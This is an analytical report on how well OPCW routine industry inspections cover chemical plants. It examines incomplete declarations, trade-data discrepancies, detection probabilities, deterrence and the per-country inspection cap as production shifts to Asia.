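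Money alone would not solve this problem. The Secretariat can train for a challenge inspection, and a new Office of Special Missions coordinates its preparations, but it cannot carry one out unless a government requests it. Arias said of the alleged chemical attacks in Sudan that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative". Governments also disagree about what evidence should count. Blaak Sow objected to accusations based on unsubstantiated media reports or other open sources, but suspicion of an undeclared programme often begins with such sources.

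Routine inspections are still useful because they make it riskier to use a declared plant for weapons. A government that builds a secret plant instead needs separate equipment, staff and supplies of ingredients, any of which may give it away. Routine work also keeps inspectors in practice for emergencies. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017), a study that the OPCW funded with EU money, treated routine and challenge inspections as parts of one system. Britain has taken the same approach in practice, questioning Russia under Article IX while asking for 241 industry inspections.

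### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about priorities, but much of it is about facts, including whether governments declare all the plants they should. Every coverage figure is based on those declarations, so if many plants are missing, true coverage is below 4%, and better targeting would only change which declared plants are inspected.

The case for inspecting a modest sample of sites also depends on each visit having a high enough chance of exposing a violation to deter cheating. If a one-day tour would usually miss a hidden production run, going from 200 visits to 241 would achieve little, and longer visits with more chemical sampling might be a better use of the money.

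The location of industry affects coverage because there is a limit on how many inspections each country can receive. The OPCW's medium-term plan notes that the geographical distribution of declarable sites is changing. If plants are concentrating in countries that already receive the maximum, raising the global number of inspections would mainly add inspections in other countries.

Finally, ranking sites by capability helps only if the most capable plants are on the list. The thresholds are set in tonnes, so a small, flexible plant could stay below them and still be able to make a dangerous quantity of nerve agent.

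## How complete the declarations are

If governments failed to declare one inspectable plant in ten, there were about 5,640 such plants at the end of 2024, and that year's 200 inspections covered 3.5% of them. If governments failed to declare one in four, there were about 6,760, the inspections covered 3%, and the average interval between visits was 34 years instead of the 25 calculated from declared plants alone.

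A plant can be missing from the declarations because its owner does not know the rule, because the country has no law or working authority to collect the information, because the declaration is late, or because the government is hiding the plant, as Syria hid a weapons production facility when it joined the treaty. Most of the evidence concerns ignorance, weak laws and lateness, none of which requires bad intent.

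### Owners who do not know the rule

Two of the most heavily traded Schedule 2 chemicals are flame retardants for plastics and textiles. Manufacturers sell them in mixtures in which only one ingredient is on the Schedule. A textile firm that buys such a mixture by its trade name could process more than a tonne of the listed ingredient in a year, enough to require a declaration, without knowing that the treaty applies to it. Several national authorities said that firms often fail to recognise or report scheduled chemicals in mixtures, according to *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

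The owner of an OCPF has no list of chemicals to consult. The duty to declare depends on tonnage, so a firm whose output grows from 190 to 210 tonnes has to declare the following spring, even if its products, equipment and customers have not changed.

National authorities have to find these firms. The CWC UK National Authority sends them a legal notice with a deadline, and they reply through an online database, according to its instructions for Schedule 3 producers, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). It collects data on any quantity of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so it should know of many firms before they handle enough to have to declare a plant. It also reviews applications to export certain chemicals and equipment, and licenses the use of the most toxic chemicals, so it may learn of a firm it has never contacted when that firm applies.

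Those leads are weaker for OCPFs, because a company that makes an unlisted solvent and sells it in Britain may never need a licence or an export permit. The annual report of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero does not explain how the authority finds such companies.

The department's figures suggest that it missed some organisations at first. The number declaring unlisted organic chemicals rose 16%, from 132 in 1997 to 153 in 1998, and has fallen fairly steadily since. Firms rarely build plants fast enough to explain that rise, so some of the new declarants had probably been above the threshold already. The number reporting smaller amounts of scheduled chemicals fell from 285 in 2006 to 193 in 2010, then rose to 289 by 2012. Trade alone is unlikely to explain that swing. A December 2009 treaty decision on weak mixtures may have brought in some firms, but the authority may also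 have changed whom it asked.

National authorities differ in how much they know about their chemical companies. Vestergaard and colleagues found that where the customs service is the national authority, it can check companies' reports against import and export records. Other authorities have no access to customs data, and one called customs a "black box". In some countries with small chemical industries, the authority knew little about its own firms. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a handbook to help companies work out whether they must declare, but it is useful only to companies that already suspect they might have to.

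### Countries without the necessary laws

A national authority can do little if the law doesn't oblige firms to answer. In 2013 the treaty's members agreed on "initial measures", the minimum that every country needs in its law even if it has no declarable plants. They include the treaty's definitions and prohibitions, penalties for breaking them, controls on scheduled chemicals, and a national authority. By 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 States Parties had laws covering all the initial measures, up from 128 a year earlier and 107 in 2013, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had either passed no such law or not told the OPCW of one. If about two countries a year continue to complete their laws, the remaining 63 will take roughly three decades.

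The initial measures are a poor guide to missing plants, however, because they do not include the duty to declare an OCPF. That duty belongs to a further set of measures for countries with declarable industry. In 2025, 118 countries reported a full declaration law for OCPFs, 15 reported a partial one, and 60 had reported none. Since only 80 countries have declared any facility, many have the law but no declared plants. The OPCW also found countries with declarable plants that had not yet reported the corresponding laws.

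Governments reported all these figures. In 2025, 136 of them answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the Secretariat generally kept the previous answers for the rest. Nine of the 27 countries without a reported law replied. Some governments told the OPCW that they did not have a full overview of their legislation on the subject.

Laws can also be out of date. Additions to Schedule 1, including the Novichok nerve agents, took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm for only 82 countries that national law covered them. Every State Party except Somalia has named a national authority, but an authority may lack the staff or data to find plants.

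### Late declarations

Of the 102 countries that submitted declarations in 2024 about their 2023 activities, 76 (74.5%) met the 30 March deadline. Both numbers include countries that reported only that they had nothing to declare, which the treaty does not require. Without them, 68 of 88 (77%) were on time, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). The on-time counts are slightly high because the Secretariat treats a country as on time if any part of its declaration arrives by the deadline.

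Countries are late with their declarations less often than in the treaty's first 15 years, but more often than a few years ago. Those with something to declare were late 48 times for 2003, eight times for 2018 and 20 times for 2023. The share on time was 82% for 2021 (OPCW, 2023) and 77% for both 2023 and 2024. At the latest deadline, 31 March 2026, 72 countries were on time, down from 76 a year earlier. Six of the 72 had nothing to declare. China, the United States, India, Germany and Japan met the deadline. Iran and the United Arab Emirates missed it, after being on time in 2025.

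Most delays probably have little effect on inspections. If the Secretariat still draws the next year's OCPFs for inspection in early November, a declaration that arrives in May is in time. Ten of the 20 late declarations for 2023 came within 30 days. Oman's list of OCPFs came on 28 October, which left little time before the draw.

The Secretariat also appears to keep a site on its list when a government fails to update the entry. According to the OPCW, governments updated the entries for 99.5% of declarable OCPFs in 2024, so only about 23 sites had outdated entries. About three of the 80 countries with OCPFs sent no update. The percentage covers only plants that the Secretariat already knew about, so it would not be lower if some plants had never been declared.

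Very late declarations can do more harm, because the one-year period for a first inspection of a Schedule 2 site can't start until the declaration arrives. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 reached the OPCW on 30 March 2026, a year late. Unlike its declaration for 2023, it covered at least one Schedule 2 site. Kazakhstan declared chemical sites for 2023 but had sent nothing for 2024 by the end of March 2026.

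In 2024 the Secretariat wrote to eight countries that had declared activities for 2022 but none for 2023, asking whether those activities were still declarable. It has less information about countries that have never declared anything. For 2023, 102 countries filed declarations and 91 did not. A country with nothing to declare may stay silent, so the Secretariat cannot easily tell whether a silent country has no declarable activities or has not checked for them. Tonga had not even sent the initial declaration due when it joined.

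### The trade check

Trade provides a check on governments' reports, because the exporting and importing countries both declare it. Every State Party declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it exported to, and imported from, every other country during the year, and the Secretariat compares the two countries' figures. It records a discrepancy if the figures differ by more than a set threshold, including when one country declares no transfer at all, as the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and one tonne for most Schedule 2 precursors.

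In principle, this could expose an undeclared plant. If a country reports buying 60 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from a neighbour that has declared no Schedule 3 plant, either someone there made it or a trader passed it on, and the Secretariat can ask which happened.

For most transfers above the threshold, the figures declared by the exporting and importing countries do not match. Declarations for 2023 showed 1,613 transfers, of which 807 were above the threshold. The figures did not match for 567 of those, or 70%, and 89 countries were involved. For 2019 they did not match for 581 of 817, or 71%. Vestergaard and colleagues give 75% for 2023, but the OPCW's counts give 70%. The rate has been above 65% every year since 2017.

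The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes of discrepancies, most of them mundane. Officials confuse kilograms with tonnes or enter litres instead of weight. They write "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January can create a discrepancy in both years. The table gives four of the guidance's examples.

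| Cause | Exporting country declares | Importing country declares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter gives 20 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical the name of another | 55 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 35-tonne gap |
| Exporter counts mixtures above 10% concentration, importer only those above 30% | 25.8 tonnes | 21 tonnes | 4.8-tonne gap |
| Exporting country leaves out firms that each shipped less than a tonne | 1.2 tonnes | 2.6 tonnes | 1.4-tonne gap |
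| Exporter reports a flame-retardant mixture, importer its two ingredients | 58 tonnes | 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes | Three discrepancies, though nothing is missing |

Other errors come from how companies trade. A firm may name the country where its customer signed the contract, or one the cargo passed through, instead of the cargo's final destination. Companies inside a customs union may not realise that a sale to a neighbouring member counts as an export. Some authorities declare the shipments they have issued permits for, including ones that companies later cancelled. In 2008 the treaty's members adopted common reporting guidelines, partly because they had not agreed on the meaning of "import" and "export", according to the WTO. The guidelines have not brought the rate close to a useful level.

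With so many innocent errors, the check barely helps analysts find a diversion. Suppose that one of the 807 transfers hid a diversion to a weapons programme, and that the diversion was certain to cause a mismatch. An analyst who picked a transfer at random would have a 1 in 807 chance of finding it, and picking only from the mismatches would raise the chance to just 1 in 567. If innocent errors affected only 5% of transfers, there would be about 41 mismatches, and the chance would be about 1 in 41. Analysts can improve their odds by starting with the most dangerous chemicals and the largest gaps, but they still have hundreds of mismatches to clear.

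Discrepancies between two governments' declarations are slow to clear. The Secretariat notifies governments in the summer after the declarations arrive, so a question about a January 2023 shipment would go out about 18 months later. The two national authorities then try to reconcile their records, which can take from several months to more than a year, and some never get a reply from the other side. A government may also answer that it has checked its data and found no error, which leaves the discrepancy unexplained.

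The check can also miss real losses. In the first example in the table, correcting the name of the chemical reduces the gap from 35 tonnes to 15. The Secretariat then stops treating it as a discrepancy, although nobody has accounted for the remaining 15 tonnes. If both countries report a shipment correctly and the buyer diverts it after delivery, their figures still match. The check does not cover the unlisted chemicals that OCPFs make, so it cannot help find the most common type of plant.

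The two countries in a transfer can report it consistently when the rules are stricter. Countries must give the OPCW advance notice of each transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical. In 2023, both countries notified and declared 28 of the 29 such transfers. The mismatch rate was therefore 3%, compared with 70%, though the number of transfers was very small.

Vestergaard and colleagues tested a way to bring some of that discipline to the other Schedules. In their shared digital ledger, the exporting and importing companies record the same shipment and see at once if their entries differ. The test used 49 chemicals and invented countries and companies, so it is too early to know how far the ledger would reduce real mismatches. It would catch misplaced decimal points, but not a company that does not know its product is on a Schedule, because that company would have no reason to log in.

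### How many plants could be missing

Most chemical plants do not have to be on the OPCW's list, because they make too little or make exempt products. The total number of undeclared plants therefore does not show how many should have been declared.

India's figures may indicate how long a list of declared plants can take to become complete. In a chart from the NACWC, India's national authority, the number of declared OCPFs rises from 360 to 532 over the first four of 13 successive counts, then stays between 518 and 576. This pattern could reflect either the authority gradually finding existing plants or a burst of construction.

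Countries without declaration laws probably have too few undeclared plants to change the worldwide total much. If each of the 60 that have reported no declaration law for OCPFs had two undeclared inspectable plants, the total would rise by 120 and coverage in 2024 would fall from 3.94% to 3.85%. Small omissions by large producers would matter more. If India's latest count of 574 omitted a tenth of the plants it should include, 64 would be missing, more than half the 120 assumed for the 60 countries combined. There is no evidence of such a shortfall in India, but neither the figures for late declarations nor the trade check would reveal one.

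## The chance that inspections on this scale find a violation

Suppose a government has declared all its plants correctly and then secretly makes nerve agent at one of them. The chance that routine inspectors catch it depends on three numbers: c, the chance that they visit that plant in a given year; d, the chance that a visit exposes the violation; and T, the number of years the violation lasts.

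In any one year the chance of exposure is c × d, so the chance of escape is 1 − c·d. To escape for T years the government must escape in every one of them, which has a probability of (1 − c·d)^T. The chance that inspectors expose the violation at some point is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − c·d)^T

At the 2024 rate, an OCPF had a 3.1% chance of being inspected in a year (c). If any visit would expose the violation (d = 1), a violation lasting ten years would have a 27% chance of being exposed, because 0.969^10 is about 0.73. If a visit had only a 50% chance of exposing it (d = 0.5), that chance would be 14%. For a Schedule 2 site, c was 18%, so a violation lasting five years would have a 64% chance of being exposed if d = 1.

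| Plant and length of violation | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCPF, 5 years | 15% | 7% | 2% |
| OCPF, 10 years | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| Schedule 2, 5 years | 64% | 38% | 9% |
| Schedule 2, 10 years | 87% | 62% | 17% |

Since c and d matter only through their product, doubling the chance that a visit exposes a violation has the same effect as doubling the number of visits. At an OCPF with d = 0.5, a ten-year violation has a 14% chance of being exposed. Returning to 241 inspections a year, with all the extra ones at OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites, would raise that chance to about 18%. Keeping the present number of visits but making each one certain to expose the violation would raise it to 27%.

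Inspectors are much less likely to catch a short violation. If the government needs the OCPF for only a year, the chance is at most 3%. Spreading the work across several plants makes detection more likely, because inspectors could catch the violation at any of them. With three OCPFs in use for ten years, the chance that inspectors expose at least one rises to 61% if d = 1 and 37% if d = 0.5.

### Unequal and linked chances

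These figures assume that every plant of a type has the same chance of a visit each year, whatever happened the year before. In practice, the Secretariat is more likely to select some OCPFs than others. If it divided the 2024 visits as it did in the 2022 plan, a higher-relevance OCPF had a 5.6% chance of a visit and any other had a 2.4% chance. Over ten years, with d = 1, these rates give a 44% chance of finding a violation at a flexible pesticide plant and a 21% chance at a plant making one simple product. The treaty's limit on visits per country lowers the chance further in countries with very many plants.

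A past visit also lowers a site's chance of being inspected again. Inspectors had visited 1,760 different OPCFs by the end of 2017 and 1,895 by the end of 2018, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018) and *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). So of the 169 OPCF visits in 2018, 135 were to new sites and 34 were repeats. If all 1,760 sites were still open to inspection, a site that inspectors had already visited had about a 1.9% chance of a visit that year, compared with 5.7% for one they had not. Plant closures would reduce this difference but probably not eliminate it. At those rates, a government that waited until after an inspection to start a ten-year violation would have faced an 18% chance of exposure, compared with 34% for the average OPCF.

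Schedule 2 sites raise a different problem, because the Secretariat plans return visits according to risk. If inspectors came back exactly every five and a half years, a five-year violation that began at a random moment would overlap with a visit 91% of the time, compared with 64% from the formula. But a government that knew the timetable could fit the violation between two visits, so regular visits would work less well than irregular ones against a government that planned around them.

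Repeat visits to the same plant are not independent tests either. A government that hid its work well enough to fool one team would probably fool the next. Suppose d averages 0.5 because any team would detect half of all violations and no team would detect the rest. A violation at a Schedule 2 site would then have a 43% chance of being found over ten years, compared with 62% if each visit had an independent 50% chance of detecting it.

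### What a visit can reveal

The OPCW's annual reports give no figure for d. Measuring it would take trials in which a host hid a mock violation and inspectors who knew nothing about it tried to find it. Without such trials, the best guide to d is what inspectors do at the plant.

The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015) includes the form inspectors fill in after an OCPF visit, which lists their aims. They check that the site matches its declaration and verify that there are no Schedule 1 chemicals, and they can take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. An OCPF declares its output only in broad bands, which would not reveal a tonne of nerve agent, so inspectors depend more on physical signs. They describe each plant's reactions and equipment and look at storage, waste treatment, laboratories and the medical centre. Few of these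 signs are conclusive. For example, a pesticide maker has a good reason to keep a stock of nerve-agent antidote, which might otherwise look suspicious.

The host controls much of what inspectors see. The treaty lets a government "manage" access at an OCPF, so staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. The form also has a space for listing any equipment the host did not allow into the country.

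OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites get five days' notice, which is probably long enough to stop a batch, flush the pipes and move the product elsewhere, though perhaps not to remove every trace from seals and waste tanks. Schedule 2 sites get only two days. According to the OPCW, governments discussed an "increase in notification days" in 2024. This would make it easier to hide a violation if the increase applied to the plants as well as to the national authorities.

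Chemical analysis is the best way to detect a violation after a plant has cleaned up the evidence, but inspectors rarely use it. They took and analysed samples in 113 industry inspections from 2006 to 2018, usually eight to eleven a year, and in only 14 from 2019 to 2024. Most of these inspections were at Schedule 2 sites. Time is not the main obstacle, since inspectors took samples at two OCPFs in 2017 and finished both inspections within the 24-hour limit.

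The OPCW reported that inspectors met all their aims at every inspection in 2017 and 2018. In those two years they visited 338 OCPFs and took samples at four. At the other 334 they verified the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals through observation, documents and what the staff told them. That may be enough to rule out an open production line, but it is weak evidence against one that the operators shut down and cleaned the day before the inspection.

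When inspectors take samples, they identify a chemical on site by comparing its measurements with an OPCW database, which held mass spectra for 4,697 chemicals at the start of 2023, according to the OPCW. A newly invented agent might match none of them, and the OCPF form directs inspectors only to scheduled chemicals.

Syria is a rare example of repeated sampling with full access, which can find chemicals that a tour would miss. The OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year, with access to every room, at two sites of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a Syrian government body. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of them, Barzah. Six years and eight rounds of inspections later, Syria still had not provided enough technical information for the OPCW to close the issue.

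Inspectors can check more at Schedule 1 facilities. According to the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016), they weigh containers of warfare agent, subtract the weight of the container and compare the result with the records. They also check production, stocks, shipments and consumption for the current year and the previous three. An operator who finished an illicit production run two years earlier would still need accounts that balanced. The form for OCPF inspections refers only to the latest declaration, so a finished run is less likely to leave a discrepancy at those sites.

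Visits to OCPFs have also become shorter or less heavily staffed, falling from 11.1 inspector-days each in 2017 to 8.3 in 2024. Some of the reduction may come from simpler paperwork, which would not make inspectors less likely to notice a violation. Still, d is probably well below 0.5 for a concealed production run at an OCPF, where inspectors give five days' warning and usually take no samples. It should be higher for a crude diversion at a Schedule 2 site, where exact quantities have to add up.

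### What inspectors have reported

Inspectors sort problems into three categories. An "uncertainty", the most serious, is a question about compliance that the team could not settle on site. The Director-General must ask the government to clear it up and must tell the Executive Council if the government cannot. An "issue requiring further attention" is a lesser problem that the Secretariat follows up with the government. The least serious category is a request to "gather further information", typically for details missing from a declaration.

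The OPCW recorded no uncertainties in 2024. Eleven inspections raised issues requiring further attention, and 108 led to requests for fuller declarations. The table compares these results with earlier years.

| Result | 2017 | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry inspections | 241 | 241 | 196 | 200 |
| With issues requiring further attention | 23 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Requests for further information | 152 | 180 | 116 | 108 |
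| At sites that were not inspectable | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The OPCW recorded no uncertainties in 2023 either. The share of inspections that raised issues requiring further attention fell from 10% in 2017 to 5% in 2018 and has stayed at 5% or 6% in the later years shown. The 2017 figure may not be comparable, because it counts observations and one inspection could produce several. Requests for further information fell from 75% of inspections in 2018 to 54% in 2024. Inspectors also now arrive less often at sites that turn out not to be inspectable, which happened 14 times in 208 inspections in 2010.

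Either better declarations or less thorough inspections could explain these falls, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which. The drop in wasted visits points to better declarations, because even a hurried team would have to check whether a site's output was above the threshold.

The share of inspections that raise issues varies widely by plant type. In 2017 and 2018 together, 24% of Schedule 2 inspections (20 of 84) raised at least one issue requiring further attention, compared with 3% of OCPF inspections (11 of 338). One reason is that Schedule 2 declarations are more detailed, so more in them can be wrong. An OCPF with the same bookkeeping faults could pass because it doesn't have to declare exact figures.

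None of this measures d directly. A firm that puts the wrong product code on a form is not trying to hide the error, so inspectors' success at finding such errors is a poor guide to how well they would detect a violation by a government that had planned for their visit.

### What a clean record proves

The OPCW says its verification activities, including trade monitoring, "ensure that scheduled chemicals are used exclusively" for permitted purposes. When it completed its 3,000th industry inspection in 2015, it said in an announcement carried by Diplomat Magazine that the four inspections completed that day "confirmed" that activities at the sites complied with the treaty.

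How much the inspection record supports such claims depends first on whether inspectors have really found no violations. The OPCW's reports for 2017, 2018, 2023 and 2024 cover 878 industry inspections and record no weapons production at any of the plants. They count 57 inspections with issues requiring further attention but don't describe each issue. The OPCW gives the number of inspections since 1997 but no total for violations found. No challenge inspection has ever taken place, which suggests that no routine inspection has caused a public crisis, but governments could have settled a problem quietly.

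If none of the 4,891 industry inspections up to August 2025 exposed a violation, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on the probability p that each inspection would expose one. The chance of finding none in n inspections is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 4,891 inspections, 3/n is 0.06%, so any higher value of p would make finding no violations less than 5% likely. Using only the 878 inspections with published results, the upper bound is 0.34%.

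The 0.06% limit is on how often inspections expose violations. It is also the limit on how often plants commit them only if every inspection of a plant in violation would have exposed it. In general, p is the share of inspected plants in violation multiplied by d, the chance that inspecting such a plant exposes the violation, so the limit on the share in violation is 0.06% divided by d. The table applies this limit to the 5,072 plants open to inspection at the end of 2024.

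| Chance that a visit exposes a violation (d) | Upper bound on share of plants in violation | Number of plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 31 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 311 |

If only sampling could expose a well-hidden run, only the 127 inspections that included sampling from 2006 to 2024 would count. Even if all of those were clean, the upper bound on the share of plants cheating would be 2.4%, or about 120 plants. These numbers are limits on how many plants could be cheating without making the clean record surprising, not estimates of how many are.

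The rule also requires the inspections to be independent and the plants to be a fair sample. Thousands of inspections went to new sites, but hundreds were repeats at the same Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 facilities, and a government could have kept its illicit work away from every inspected site. A weapons programme may need only one plant, and even the lowest bound allows for three plants in violation.

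A clean record in industrial inspections does not rule out undeclared weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 such Syrian aerial bombs in August 2026.

### Deterrence when visits are rare

Inspections can succeed without catching anyone if the risk of being caught deters governments from violating the convention. Inspection theory, a branch of game theory that developed around arms control in the 1960s, treats this as a contest between an inspector who can't make enough visits and a violator who knows about that limit.

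In the simplest version, a government gains G if it gets away with a violation and loses L if inspectors expose it. It refrains from the violation if P × L is greater than (1 − P) × G, which means L must be more than (1 − P)/P times G. For a ten-year violation at an OCPF, the loss has to be at least 2.7 times the gain if d = 1, six times if d = 0.5, and 32 times if d = 0.1. For a five-year violation at a Schedule 2 site with d = 1, the loss has to be only a little over half the gain.

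So a low visit rate can deter a government that has a lot to lose, such as one that depends on trade and alliances and has little military use for nerve agent. It is much less likely to deter a government that expects weak penalties or believes its survival is at stake. A quick violation is also harder to deter. If the violator needs an OCPF for only one year and d is 0.5, the loss must be 64 times the gain to deter it.

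Deterrence is stronger than this arithmetic implies, for two reasons. Governments don't know d either, and a cautious one may overestimate the inspectors' ability. An employee or a foreign intelligence service may also expose a violator, and a routine visit could then confirm the suspicion. But if governments expect an exposed violator to go unpunished, L is small, and extra inspections will not make up for it.

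The theory also applies to choosing which plants to inspect. A violator will look for the plant that offers the most useful capacity for the least risk, so inspectors should visit the more useful plants more often, until no plant is a better choice for the violator than the others. The weighted draw for OCPFs roughly follows this logic.

A government could still pick a site that inspectors are unlikely to visit, because the scoring formula is public and any government can work out which of its own plants score lowest. With 5% of first-time visits, the roughly 790 plants in the lowest-scoring third of never-inspected OCPFs would have had about seven visits in 2018. At that rate, a ten-year violation at one of them would have about an 8% chance of exposure even if d = 1. Such a plant would usually be a poor choice for making nerve agent. Refitting it would cost money and might attract attention,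 but the government could do the work slowly.

The state could also leave the plant off its declarations. For routine inspections, c would then be zero, and so P would also be zero, no matter how thoroughly inspectors checked other plants.

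## The move of chemical production to Asia and where inspectors go

A declared plant's chance of inspection also depends on its country. The treaty's yearly limit on inspections in one country stops rising once the country has 340 Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs combined. Much of the chemical industry's growth has been in China, which is subject to one country's limit however many plants it builds.

### How far production has moved

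Cefic, the trade association of European chemical companies, publishes figures on world chemical sales, but no single series runs from 1997, when the treaty came into force, to today. The table below therefore combines three sets of figures. The 1999 figures are Cefic estimates reproduced in Corporate Watch's *Profile of the chemical industry* (2000). The shares for 2000 and 2010 come from BusinessEurope (2025), a federation of employers' organisations. The other rows come from Cefic's website and its *Facts & Figures 2023* (2023).

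| Year | China | All of Asia | European Union | Includes pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | – | 27% | 29% | Yes |
| 2000 | 6% | 31% | 30% | Probably |
| 2010 | 22% | 45% | 23% | Probably |
| 2009 | 24% | – | 21% | No |
| 2022 | 44% | At least 53% | 14% | No |
| 2024 | 46% | – | 13% | No |

The rows with and without pharmaceuticals are not strictly comparable, since drugs made up about a quarter of EU chemical output in 1999. The EU also gained members over the period. But both sets show production shifting to Asia, as do other sources. The trade magazine CHEManager (2012) puts China's share at 6.4% in 2000 and 24.4% in 2010. United Nations figures show the Asia-Pacific region's share of chemical output by value rising from 29% in 2003 to 45% in 2010 and 49% in 2012.

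Sales are a poor guide to the number of plants, because they rise with prices. EU sales grew 23% in 2022, though Cefic called the region's output that year disappointing. World sales grew 45% between 2018 and 2022, but the number of inspectable OCPFs grew only 4% between 2018 and 2024, from 4,264 to 4,441. Sales also depend on plant size. India had about 2% of world sales in 2022, but its latest count of 574 OCPFs is about 12% of all those declared. China, with 46% of sales, could therefore have a much smaller share of the world's plants.

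National figures give some evidence that plants, as well as sales, have moved to Asia. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2024), the number of British organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals more than halved between 1998 and 2023. India's count of OCPFs has risen, though not necessarily because new plants were built.

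### Sites and visits by region

The OPCW sorts its members into five regional groups. The Asian group includes the Middle East, and "Western Europe and Others" includes the United States, Canada and Australia. The next table combines the OPCW's regional figures for 2017 with those for 2018. Its last two columns cover only OCPFs and come from the 2022 plan.

| Regional group | Share of inspectable sites | Inspections, 2017 and 2018 | Revisit interval | Share of OCPFs, late 2021 | Share of OCPF visits, 2022 plan |
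|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58% | 214 (44%) | 26 years | 59% | 51% |
| Western Europe and Others | 32% | 191 (40%) | 16 years | 31% | 32% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 38 (8%) | 13 years | 5% | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 34 (7%) | 11 years | 4% | 8% |
| Africa | 1% | 5 (1%) | 19 years | 1% | 1% |

On average, sites in Asia went ten years longer between inspections than sites in Western Europe and Others. The intervals for the three smallest groups are rough, because the OPCW rounds their shares of sites to whole percentages and the number of inspections can vary widely from year to year. Latin America, for example, received 12 inspections in 2017 and 26 in 2018.

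The gap was smaller in the 2022 plan, which gave Asia about 83 of 162 OCPF visits. Asia would have received about 96 if the visits had matched each region's share of OCPFs. The year before, according to the OPCW's figures, Asia received 76 visits, compared with 96 under the same calculation. The gap in 2017 and 2018 looks larger partly because those figures include Schedule 1 and 2 facilities, which inspectors visit far more often and which may be more common outside Asia. The Secretariat also changed its selection method in 2019.

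### The limit on visits to one country

The computer draw is not the main reason for Asia's smaller share. In the 2022 draw, the number of OCPFs selected in each country closely followed the number of inspectable OCPFs there, with a correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation fell to 0.89 after the Secretariat applied the treaty's limit, and in the 2021 plan it fell from 0.95 to 0.79.

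Paragraph 13 of Part IX of the Verification Annex limits a country to three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, up to a total of 20. Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 inspections do not count towards this limit. When a country reaches it, the Secretariat skips any further sites drawn there and inspects sites in other countries instead, in the order they were drawn.

| Declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | Most visits in a year | Highest possible coverage | Shortest average interval |
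|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 3 years |
| 60 | 6 | 10% | 10 years |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 17 years |
| 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 30 years |
| 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% | 75 years |

Coverage can therefore fall when production moves between countries, even if the number of plants worldwide stays the same. If 1,500 sites were spread evenly over 15 countries, each country would have 100 sites and could receive eight visits a year, so inspectors could make up to 120 visits and cover 8% of the sites. If all 1,500 were in one country, they could make at most 20 visits. The European industry resembles the first case because each EU member has its own limit and even Germany, the largest producer, accounted for only 30% of EU chemical sales in 2022.

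### Which countries reach the limit

The OPCW said some countries reached the limit in the 2021 and 2022 plans, but it did not name them. Its public reports on site selection show each country as an unlabelled dot on a chart, and its annual reports do not break down declared sites or industry inspections by country. Inspectors' reports on individual plants are confidential, and NACWC's *Verification* describes them as highly protected. Governments can still publish their own totals, as India and Britain do.

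India has certainly reached the limit. It has had more than 340 OCPFs throughout its published series, so its maximum is 20 visits a year. According to NACWC, inspectors made 20 visits to its Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs in 2014 and 2017, and 19 in 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2019. By 18 June 2024 India had received 383 industry inspections of all types, about 8% of the world total.

Britain also seems to have reached its limit, which is much lower. In 2015, 91 British organisations declared unlisted organic chemicals and six declared under Schedule 3. If each had one site, the limit was seven visits, and Britain received seven. The same was true in 2016 and 2019. A country with a modest industry can therefore reach its limit while having each site inspected more often. From 2015 to 2019, inspectors visited British OCPFs six times a year on average, or about once every 14 years for each organisation.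 India's OCPFs received 17 visits a year, or about one every 32 years for each site.

British coverage rose largely because the industry shrank. From 2004 to 2008, inspectors made about four OCPF visits a year in Britain, one for every 34 organisations. Visits then rose by about half while the number of organisations fell by a third. India's coverage probably rose as well, since it received 12 OCPF visits from 2004 to 2008 and 85 from 2015 to 2019. In 2023, Britain received six industry inspections, four of them at OCPFs, and India received 22.

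China publishes less, but the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reports that the country received its 500th industry inspection in 2024. UNODA describes China's chemical industry as the world's largest. China had received about 11% of all industry inspections up to then, while it accounts for 46% of world chemical sales. A fairer comparison would use China's share of declared plants, which the OPCW does not give.

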